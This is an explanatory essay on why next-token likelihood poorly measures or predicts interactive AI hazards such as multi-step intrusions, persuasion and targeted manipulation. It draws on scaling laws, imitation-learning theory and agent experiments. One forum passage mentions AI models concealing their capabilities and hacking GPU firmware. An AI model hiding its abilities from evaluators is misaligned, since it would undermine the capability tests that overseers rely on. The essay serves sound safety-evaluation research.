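# Interactive and agentic hazards that next-token likelihood does not measure

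## What next-token likelihood measures and which hazards arise in interaction

Given the beginning of a document, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until the tokens that actually come next get high probability. They track its progress by measuring the probability it gives to the actual next tokens in documents they kept out of training.

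Models trained this way now do more than continue documents: they run commands on computers, hold long conversations and give practical advice to people who act on it. Several of the dangers that AI developers test for arise in these uses. A model might break into a network, talk people into something, exploit one person's weaknesses, or coach a novice through practical work that ought to stay hard. Researchers have hoped to use the prediction score to predict such abilities. How well that can work depends first on what the score measures.

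### Next-token loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Next-token loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to each actual next token of a text. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ:

loss = −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The term p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position i, given the tokens before it. Lower loss means better prediction. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one assigned 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one assigned a probability near 0 adds a lot. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

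Perplexity expresses the same loss on a different scale, as e raised to the loss in nats. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect guessing. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), perplexity is 1 for a model that is always certain and right, equals the vocabulary size for a model that spreads its probability evenly, and is infinite for a model that gives the true token probability zero.

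Both numbers are averages per token, so they can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases its conversion on the fact that the total number of bits a model needs for a text is the same whether it is then divided by words or by bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a plain English character takes up one. Dividing the total loss in bits by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) credits Gao and colleagues with popularizing this measure in 2020.

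An invented example shows the conversion. The text is "The cat sat down", and each token after the first includes the space before it.

| Token | Bytes | Probability given to it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| sat | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| down | 5 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole text | 16 | | 12 |

Twelve bits over four tokens is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, per token. Perplexity is 2³ = 8. Twelve bits over sixteen bytes is 0.75 bits per byte.

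Tokenizers differ enough in bytes per token to affect comparisons of per-token loss. *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest for compact models, reports that a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes of text per token and a vocabulary of 8,192 covers about 3.7. A loss of 2.08 nats per token would therefore be 1.25 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.81 with the larger one.

Bits per byte is the usual measure for comparing models with different tokenizers, but it is imperfect. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral score should rate all such models alike, yet on English web text the score was best for a vocabulary of about 24,000. They also examined a 24-layer network that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different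 tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics problems, where −1 would mean that bits per byte predicted the scores perfectly. One can't extend this result to a family of models that share a tokenizer, but it is a reason not to treat a small gap in bits per byte between two companies' models as a gap in ability.

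### Grading on text that someone else wrote

The grader computes those twelve bits by giving the model the true preceding text at every position, whatever the model would have written itself. Suppose the model would have written "dog" after "The". The grader records the 1/16 probability that the model gave to "cat", then supplies "The cat" as the context for the next prediction. A bad guess therefore adds to the total at its own position but doesn't affect later predictions.

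Every model is also scored on the same text. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a validation set of 18,523 documents drawn from books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit, computer code and Wikipedia. Nothing the tested model does can change this text, which is useful because two laboratories can score two models a year apart and compare the results.

Suppose a model answers a telephone helpline for home internet, and a caller has lost the connection. The model asks which lights are on, the caller reports an orange one, the model suggests a restart, and the caller unplugs the wrong box. The model is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The environment is whatever responds to those actions, here the caller and the router together. A trajectory is the full record of the call, with actions and responses in order. The setting is a closed loop because the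 model's outputs change the inputs it receives next. The natural score is the success rate, the share of calls that end with a working connection, by whatever route.

One could instead compute the model's next-token loss on the transcript of a call that a good technician handled. The loss would reflect a fair amount of knowledge about routers. But the caller in the transcript is answering the technician's questions, whereas on a live call the caller answers the model's. If the model asks a muddled question, the caller's next remark may be unlike anything in any transcript.

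### Four hazards that depend on a response

The helpline is harmless. The abilities that worry safety researchers have the same structure.

A multi-step cyber operation is an attack on a computer system in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, an attacker might find a way in, then gain wider access, then reach the data. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through messages or conversation. Targeted manipulation is influencing a particular person by deceiving them or exploiting their circumstances and weaknesses. Tacit procedural skill is practical competence in a laboratory or workshop that people have not written down, or cannot fully write down. It becomes a hazard when a model supplies enough of it for a novice to carry out dangerous work.

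In all four cases, the outcome depends on a response from outside the model. A server accepts or rejects the login, a voter shrugs or has second thoughts, and a cell culture grows or dies. Even a leaflet, which involves no conversation, persuades nobody until somebody reads it and reacts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that tests for dangerous capabilities assess what a model can enable an actor (or sometimes the model itself) to accomplish. Prepared text cannot show this because it doesn't contain what happens after the model acts.

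### Why loss looked like an alarm

Testing whether a model can accomplish a task is slow. It requires people, machines or materials, and usually a nearly finished model. Measuring next-token loss requires only a file of text and some computing time, and developers have it from the first hours of training because the training process computes it anyway. A series of results beginning in 2020 showed that this loss falls in a regular pattern, which made it look like more than a convenient measure.

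In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. With ample data, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). The early part of a training run roughly predicted the loss a much longer run would reach. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, differed from loss on text like the training data by a nearly constant amount, so measuring one seemed enough to estimate the others.

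Later work usually adds a minimum loss to the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C is model size, data or computing power, L∞ is the loss that no amount of C removes, and α determines how quickly the loss falls as C grows. It treats the law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that the power law itself has no settled explanation, so the extrapolations rest on the pattern having held so far.

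Kaplan and his co-workers noted that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, just as smooth growth in a whole economy does not indicate which technologies are behind it. Two years later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examined this gap between loss and capability. Its central example was three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Loss showed no such jump over the same range. The paper compared predicting performance on one task to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average, because any one task is "a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution".

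Developers kept using loss, with good reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It chose loss because loss is less noisy than other measures. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems from the HumanEval set, excluding the 15 hardest. Those forecasts did well on most groups of problems but were too optimistic about the easiest group. The report calls accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety and adds that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

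Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) allowed loss to help decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and gave loss on a test set as one example of how to track the increase. The test results depended on the model's trajectories. For autonomy, Anthropic planned to give the model tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and treat passing half of the tasks as a warning sign.

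The timetable depended on knowing how far a model was from a threshold, and the policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In an October 2024 update to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) scheduled a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when the company judged a new model significantly more capable.

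### How an average hides a skill

A model can acquire a dangerous skill without a noticeable change in its loss curve. Suppose the skill helps predict one token in 100,000 in ordinary text and lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats. This multiplies the probability of the correct token by e², about 7.4, which is enough to raise it from 0.1 to 0.74. But the average loss falls by only 2/100,000, or 0.00002 nats.

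Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the parameters of a model whose loss is 2 nats would lower its loss by about 0.1 nats, five thousand times as much as the new skill did. They also found that loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, so 0.02% more compute would lower the average loss as much as the new skill did. That change is too small to notice on a loss curve.

One remedy is to measure next-token loss on text chosen for its relevance to the hazard. In March 2024 the forum post *DeepMind* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) drew attention to Google DeepMind's new tests for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and cyber-security. One commenter criticized the cyber-security tests that asked a model to spot vulnerabilities in code, because the samples seemed to give too little context to tell whether a vulnerability was there, and because nobody knew what a score of 90%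 would imply about real attacks. The commenter added that if testers did not care what a score meant, they might as well use something simpler and less noisy, such as next-token loss on a corpus of text about cyber-security.

A specialised corpus reduces the dilution that comes from averaging likelihood over all tokens. If a skill affects one token in 100 there, a gain of 2 nats on each of those tokens moves the average by 0.02 nats, a thousand times more than if it affected one token in 100,000. Some dilution remains because common strings still outweigh rare ones. For this reason, *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, provides a separate average for each vocabulary entry.

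Schaeffer and Koyejo split a model's loss on a multiple-choice answer, measured in bits, into three parts: giving one of the listed options at all, picking the right one, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. For an untrained model on MMLU, a broad exam, the loss on the correct answer averaged about 135 bits, and picking the right option accounted for 40 of them.

Whichever corpus is chosen, someone other than the model wrote it. The same commenter cared most about models that use tools and reason through problems, and measuring loss on a cyber-security textbook involves neither.

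### Measuring a hazard and predicting one

In a second forum discussion, a post argued that on some tasks where accuracy jumps suddenly as models grow, the log probability of the right answer rises smoothly beforehand, so researchers might be able to predict dangerous behaviour. A reader agreed that this could work for short answers, but asked which log-likelihood one should plot to predict the ability to conceal capabilities or to hack the firmware of a GPU, the kind of chip on which AI models run.

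An intrusion is harder to score than a three-digit sum, which has one right answer that a tester can write down in advance. Many routes can work, and what the attacker should type at the fifth step depends on what the machine returned at the fourth. Some proposed watching only the direction of the trend. If the probability of a worrying behaviour keeps rising with scale, they would treat that as a bad sign, without expecting to learn when the behaviour will appear. Others doubted that even the trend is informative, because the probability curves might look the same for tasks where performance jumps and tasks where it never does. Larger models may also give more probability to coherent text in general, so a rise in the probability of a coherent plan may be weak evidence about that plan in particular.

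The commenter who discussed cyber-security suggested using loss as a measurement in place of a test, while the one who asked about firmware wanted a forecast. A barometer helps predict rain even though it measures air pressure. Loss could similarly help predict a hazard it does not measure, so the claim that loss does not predict this hazard needs separate support from the claim that loss does not measure it.

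Next-token loss does not measure interactive hazards because it depends only on a model and a fixed text, whereas a success rate depends on a model and an environment that responds to it. Even if the two moved together in every model ever built, they would still be different quantities, and someone who wanted to know whether a model can break into a given network would still have to test the model on that network.

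Whether next-token loss predicts interactive hazards is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from case to case. Loss might forecast success at hacking but not at persuasion. The relation might hold within one company's family of models but not across companies, or it might hold only until a new training method changes how models act without changing how well they predict documents. A test would use models whose loss and hazard scores are both known, fit a relation on some of them, and check whether it forecasts the others' hazard scores better than a cruder guess does. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast took a similar form, but it extrapolated from computing power and the rates at which smaller models had solved the problems, not from loss. It showed that success on short, self-contained programming problems can be predictable, but it did not show whether loss would have predicted that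 success, and the problems involved no interaction.

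## Why predicting text well does not imply succeeding as an agent

Researchers have proved that, under some conditions, a model that predicts expert writing very well will also act like an expert. To see where this fails, we can compare what goes into a success rate with what goes into next-token loss.

### The formula for a success rate

An agent receives a first observation o₀, takes an action a₀, gets a response o₁, and goes on until the run ends. Let hₜ be the history before action t, meaning the task and all the actions and responses so far. Let π(aₜ | hₜ) be the probability that the agent takes action aₜ after that history, and E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) the probability that the environment then responds with oₜ₊₁. Multiplying these along a run gives the probability of that trajectory. Adding up the products for every trajectory that reaches the goal gives the success rate:

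success rate = Σ p(o₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), summed over all successful trajectories

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses the product inside the sum to compare agents. It treats an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the program that assembles the model's input from the history and turns the model's text into actions. An action usually takes many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities, so the token probabilities used to calculate next-token loss also appear in this formula. But the formula also includes the environment's probabilities and sums over every route to the goal.

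The earlier example of a helpline for home internet can illustrate this with invented numbers. The model opens by asking about the lights with probability 0.7, the caller describes them correctly with probability 0.8, and the model then names the right fix with probability 0.9. This route adds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 to the success rate. With probability 0.3 the model instead suggests a restart straight away, which works 40% of the time and adds 0.12. If no other route works, the success rate is about 62%. With a flustered caller who describes the lights correctly only half the time, the same model's success rate falls to about 44%, even though its probabilities, and therefore its loss on any text, have not changed.

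### Histories of the agent's own making

Next-token loss is an average over histories that people rather than the model produced. Researchers have studied the consequences longest in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's next action from what the expert had seen so far. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning in which each action is a token. Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that standard prediction methods assume predictions don't affect the world, but an agent's predictions do.

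Behaviour cloning trains a learner to minimise error in the situations an expert meets, but the learner's results depend on its errors in the situations it meets once it is in control (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). When nobody knows exactly how the environment works, the only way to find out which situations the learner will reach is to let it act.

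The situations an agent faces quickly diverge from those in its training data. By its second action, an agent is reading a history that contains its own first action and the response to it. Experienced administrators seldom delete the wrong file, so their logs seldom show how to recover when that happens. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this effect as a recurring problem in self-driving, where a system's error on held-out recordings often diverges dramatically from its driving performance. In text generation, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that errors accumulate and degrade the text as a model continues its own output, and that perplexity fails to capture this accumulation.

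Fujikawa and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used shared recordings to estimate how differently two agents would behave. Their error bound includes a term for the mismatch between the recorded histories and those the agents would produce themselves, and this term grows with the maximum length of a run. Comparing two models on ordinary documents introduces no such term.

### One decisive token in 10,000

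Next-token loss gives every token the same weight, but an agent's success may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a run takes 10,000 tokens and can succeed only if the model produces one particular token at one particular point, such as the option that makes a program write to the right disk. One model gives that token a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. If they agree on everything else, their losses on a recording of a successful run differ by ln(500)/10,000, or about 0.0006 nats per token, while their success rates differ by a factor of 500. If the rest of the run goes well 80% of the time, the first model succeeds 0.08% of the time and the second succeeds 40% of the time.

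If the loss covers the whole transcript, part of it measures how well the model predicts the computer's replies, which the agent never has to write.

The factor of 500 applies only if the agent gets one try. If it can try the same step twenty times without penalty, the weaker model succeeds at least once about 2% of the time and the stronger one almost always does, so the ratio shrinks to about 50. The environment determines whether the agent can retry, and the recording may not show this.

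### What static loss leaves out

A model's conditional probabilities, together with its scaffold and environment, determine everything the agent does except for the randomness when the scaffold samples tokens, so acting well is not a separate property of the model. Someone who had the probability of every token after every possible history, and a full description of the environment, could compute the success rate from the formula without running the agent. Static loss, however, does not account for which histories the agent will reach or which runs end well.

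Averaging likelihoods loses information that another way of using them might partly recover. Fujikawa and colleagues tested this with 100 open-weight models and 500 recorded trajectories from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Two of the models had generated the trajectories, and all 100 assigned probabilities to the 10,388 recorded actions. The researchers then ran every model on 50 other tasks and predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. Predictions based on average log-likelihood correlated with actual success rates at only 0.20, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on the number of parameters. But when the researchers subtracted each model's average, they were left with the pattern of which actions it assigned higher or lower probability in which situations. Predictions from models with similar patterns reached a correlation of 0.88.

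In that experiment, the knowledge of outcomes came from running the other 99 models. The pattern also did not hold equally well in other environments. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, the same method scored 0.28, compared with 0.64 for the number of parameters.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes fifty steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and a single wrong step ruins the run. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its runs, while one that gets 98% right finishes only 36%. On a recording of the correct steps, the two agents' losses differ by ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01 nats per step. If a step takes 100 tokens, that is 0.0001 nats per token.

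In most real tasks, an agent can repair some of its errors. If an agent gets 98% of its steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps are fatal, and it finishes about 90% of 50-step tasks (0.998⁵⁰). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but can't repair anything finishes only about 60%, despite making half as many errors. Testing an agent's predictions against a recording of correct steps gives some idea of its error rate, but the recording contains no errors to repair, so the repair rate has to be measured by experiment.

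*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make an error and more steps on which to keep doing badly afterward, when it may be in a situation that no expert ever recorded. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. For fifty steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound is 50, which guarantees nothing because the total loss over fifty steps can't exceed 50 anyway.

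This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that it does occur, and cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen from 2006. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, with error rate ε as long as the item before is correct. When it has to work from its own outputs instead, the expected number of errors in T items can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

Suppose a model gives fifty yes-or-no answers, each of which depends on the previous one, and has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step. One mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it, so the model gives 14.6 wrong answers on average. If the model is given the correct previous answer each time, as it is when scored on a static text, it gives one wrong answer on average.

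The learner's extra cost doesn't have to grow with the square of task length. Ross and colleagues also show that it is at most uTε if the expert, taking over after any single error, could always limit the resulting extra cost to u. With u = 3 and the numbers above, that would be 3 instead of 50. But ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which recordings of the expert don't contain. To reduce this error rate, the researchers devised DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. It did better than earlier methods on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

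### When loss on an expert's runs guarantees success

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) raises the strongest objection to the argument so far. It proves that minimising log loss, as language models do in training, can guarantee good performance in a closed loop, and that the guarantee need not weaken as tasks get longer.

Their proof looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner starts where the expert starts, in the same environment. Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, both have seen the same history. So the chance that the learner departs at some point during a run is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. If the total reward for a run always lies between 0 and R,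 a departure can't cost more than R, however early it happens and however many steps follow. The result is

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 4R × D²

where J is the expected total reward. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the two give to a trajectory. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 2 when they have nothing in common. A learner that picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a finite set of M candidates, using n recorded runs, gets D² down to 2 ln(M/δ)/n or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps appears in neither expression. For experts who vary their behaviour, Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound that in general tightens more slowly as n grows.

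The success formula gives a simpler version of the same idea when the expert never varies and always succeeds. The expert's runs are then among the successful trajectories in the sum, so the learner succeeds at least as often as it copies the expert from start to finish. The chance of doing that is at least e^(−L), where L is the learner's average total loss on the expert's actions over a run. The 98% agent has a loss of 0.0202 nats on each of fifty steps, so L is 1.01, and e^(−1.01) is the 36% computed above.

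This is a lower bound on the success rate, and there is no corresponding upper bound. The agent that repaired its errors had the same L and succeeded 90% of the time. A model might even give the expert's commands a probability near zero and still solve the task every time in a different way, so high loss on an expert's runs does not prove that a model is harmless. Estimates based on one reference solution have the same problem.

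The floor also depends on the total loss, which has to be tiny by the standards of language modelling. If the fifty steps take 5,000 tokens, a total of 1.01 nats is 0.0002 nats per token. Real experts vary their wording, so some loss is unavoidable, and only the excess matters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that implies the learner's success rate is below the expert's by at most the square root of the total excess loss. To guarantee this way that a model is within 10 percentage points of the expert, the excess must stay below 0.01 nats for the whole run, or 0.000002 nats per token. Nobody knows the unavoidable loss that precisely, so a measured loss can't show that a model meets this condition.

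In simpler settings the theory holds up well. Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy other networks in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The gap in performance between the copies and the originals hardly depended on the length of the run. In the walking task, loss on held-out recordings tracked reward closely during training. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to copy another one that closes open brackets in the right order. In this task, the copy did get worse as sequences got longer. They attribute this to the task becoming harder to learn, and suspect that language models likewise accumulate errors because it is difficult to match the expert closely enough, rather than because of a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

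In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that during behaviour cloning, reward over long runs swung sharply from one small update to the next while the loss barely moved. Averaging the network's parameters over successive updates largely removed these swings. The two findings are compatible because a guarantee only limits how badly a policy can perform. Where the loss isn't low enough for a tight guarantee, two policies with nearly the same loss can still perform very differently.

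The guarantee that doesn't weaken with length has these conditions:

- The recordings come from an expert acting in the environment that the learner will face.
- The learner is able to represent the expert's policy, a condition that researchers call realizability.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed range.
- The set of policies the learner chooses from doesn't become more complex as runs get longer. Using the same parameters at every step, as language models do, helps with this, though the bracket task shows that it may not be enough.

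Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the dependence on length can return without realizability, when the learner can't fully imitate the expert. If the best policy the learner can represent is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert's, next-token prediction may settle on a worse policy, whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the number of tokens until it reaches a constant. They prove that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in general. Another statistical method can, but it requires a computation that is impractical at present.

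### Observing an action and taking it

A model may fail to imitate an expert because the expert knew something that the records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. No predictor without the expert's knowledge could achieve a lower loss on those records. But when the model plays the game itself, it opens a box at random, predicts a prize with certainty, and finds a frog half the time.

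The mistake lies in what the model infers from the action. When someone watches the expert open box 1, the action is evidence that the prize is there, because the expert's knowledge led to it. When the model opens box 1, only its own random choice led to it, and the action is evidence of nothing. Causal inference has a notation for this. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. Then

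P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

where "do" marks an action that the agent takes itself. Training on other people's records teaches the model the probability without the "do". For its own actions it needs the one with it.

A model that mistakes its own choices for evidence can keep making the wrong choice despite plenty of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that knows these numbers, but not which machine is best, imitates the expert for twenty rounds. In three runs, it treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, and in two of those it got stuck on a wrong machine. In one of these two, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five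 of the twenty rounds. In three other runs, it treated its choices as its own actions and learned only from the payouts, and each time it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

The model in the simulation got stuck because it treated its own choices as an expert's. If an expert plays machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one of the others, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If machine 3 then fails to pay, those odds go down by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The model applies both factors to its own choices, so its odds on machine 3 double each time it plays the machine and loses.

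A language model's own output can mislead it in the same way. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it repeats that there are cheeseburgers. Its first answer is still part of the text it is continuing, and it treats that answer as evidence about the menu because people who made such statements in its training data had usually seen the menu.

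The harm is negligible if the environment's responses soon reveal the hidden facts, or if the expert had no hidden knowledge. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because even a collection containing every possible sequence would leave out what the expert knew. The researchers propose training in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. This resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own actions, also supplies histories that static text lacks.

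### Which conditions fail for the four hazards

The condition on reward is easy to meet in all four cases. If a run scores 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 when it doesn't, the total reward stays between 0 and 1, however long the run. The conditions on the recordings and on the learner's ability to represent the expert are harder to meet.

Multi-step cyber operations come closest to meeting the conditions under which good prediction would indicate success. A developer can record skilled attackers in a test network, including every command and reply, and measure a model's loss on the commands. The attackers see much the same screens as the model would. But ordinary training documents include published accounts of intrusions, which tend to leave out the dead ends and most of what the machines returned. The author of such an account already knew which way in had worked, so a model that learns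 from it is learning from someone who knew things the model won't know when it acts. Even good recordings only describe the test network, and a real target may respond differently.

In persuasion, the environment is a person. A transcript of a successful conversation shows how one listener responded to one speaker, and another listener may respond differently to the same words. The speaker may also have been reacting to a tone of voice or a shared past that the transcript doesn't contain. A large and varied set of transcripts might approximate the right environment reasonably well for persuading people in general, but it would still lack this context.

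That solution is not available for targeted manipulation, because the environment is one particular person. Quite possibly nobody has ever manipulated this person successfully, or nobody has recorded it. In that case, there are no expert trajectories on which to measure a loss, so the theorem cannot be applied.

Recordings of tacit procedural skill may exist, but their text leaves out how the expert's hands move in response to the look or feel of a material. A loss computed on text can't measure what nobody wrote down. The model also doesn't perform these actions. It gives advice that a novice carries out with more or less skill, so in the success formula the novice's hands are part of the environment.

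## How agents accumulate errors and recover from them

In theory, two agents with nearly the same prediction error can have very different success rates. Experiments show that this also happens in practice, and that much of the difference comes from what an agent does after a mistake.

### Prediction error and driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of networks to steer a car through a simulated town by imitating an automated expert. They measured each network's average error in predicting the expert's steering angle on recorded drives. Then they let each network steer on sets of 25 trips and counted how many it completed. The correlation between prediction error and driving quality was surprisingly weak. A network could drive catastrophically badly despite very low error, or well despite fairly high error.

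One likely reason is that an average doesn't show whether errors cancel out or accumulate over time. A car wobbles along the correct path if its network errs a little to the left and then a little to the right, but it eventually crashes if the errors are the same size and always to the left.

The researchers found two ways to make the offline test correlate better with driving performance. They added images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side, which look more like what a car sees when it has drifted off course. They also replaced the usual mean squared error with other measures, some of which correlated with driving performance more than 60% better. However, they needed the simulator to find out which offline test to use.

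### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Those networks reacted only to the current image and speed. A language model also reads what it has written so far, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to study the effect of this. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. It doesn't need to plan or recall facts from training.

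All but the smallest models completed the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so errors accumulating at a small constant rate don't fully explain the failures.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the whole history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so the length of the text wasn't the problem for them. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and using larger models did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue an error-filled history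 with another error.

A static test that used a transcript of correct sums would miss this effect, because the largest models looked nearly perfect when given that error-free history.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Perhaps the training made them aim for success instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have ignored the earlier answers, since the software deletes their reasoning from previous turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to old totals. In line with the second explanation, other models also did better when the researchers removed older turns from the context. Telling models to recheck their work did not reliably help.

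Adding up numbers is very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it depends on judging by hand which step went wrong.

### Two models in the same situation

Reinforcement learning might raise a model's success rate without improving its typical step if it changes how the model deals with its own mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models, mainly 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They trained each model on multi-turn tasks, in most experiments rewarding it only for the final result, and compared it with the same model before this training.

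Reading the two models' runs isn't enough to compare their steps, because the models get into different situations. The researchers collected situations from the middle of runs, half from each model, and put both models in each one with the same history. Each model proposed sixteen next actions, and the researchers compared their average quality.

This requires scoring single actions, which is possible in two of their tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a small grid, and the researchers could calculate exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterward. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it. An action's score is the share of tests the program passes.

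The trained 4-billion-parameter model chose a better action than the base model in 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. Its average quality was no better than the base model's, and if anything slightly worse. The researchers then injected an error just before the comparison, by making a random move that took the agent farther from the goal in FrozenLake and by having a smaller model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT. After these errors, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. It also finished the task from there more often than the base model, by 51.3% to 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT.

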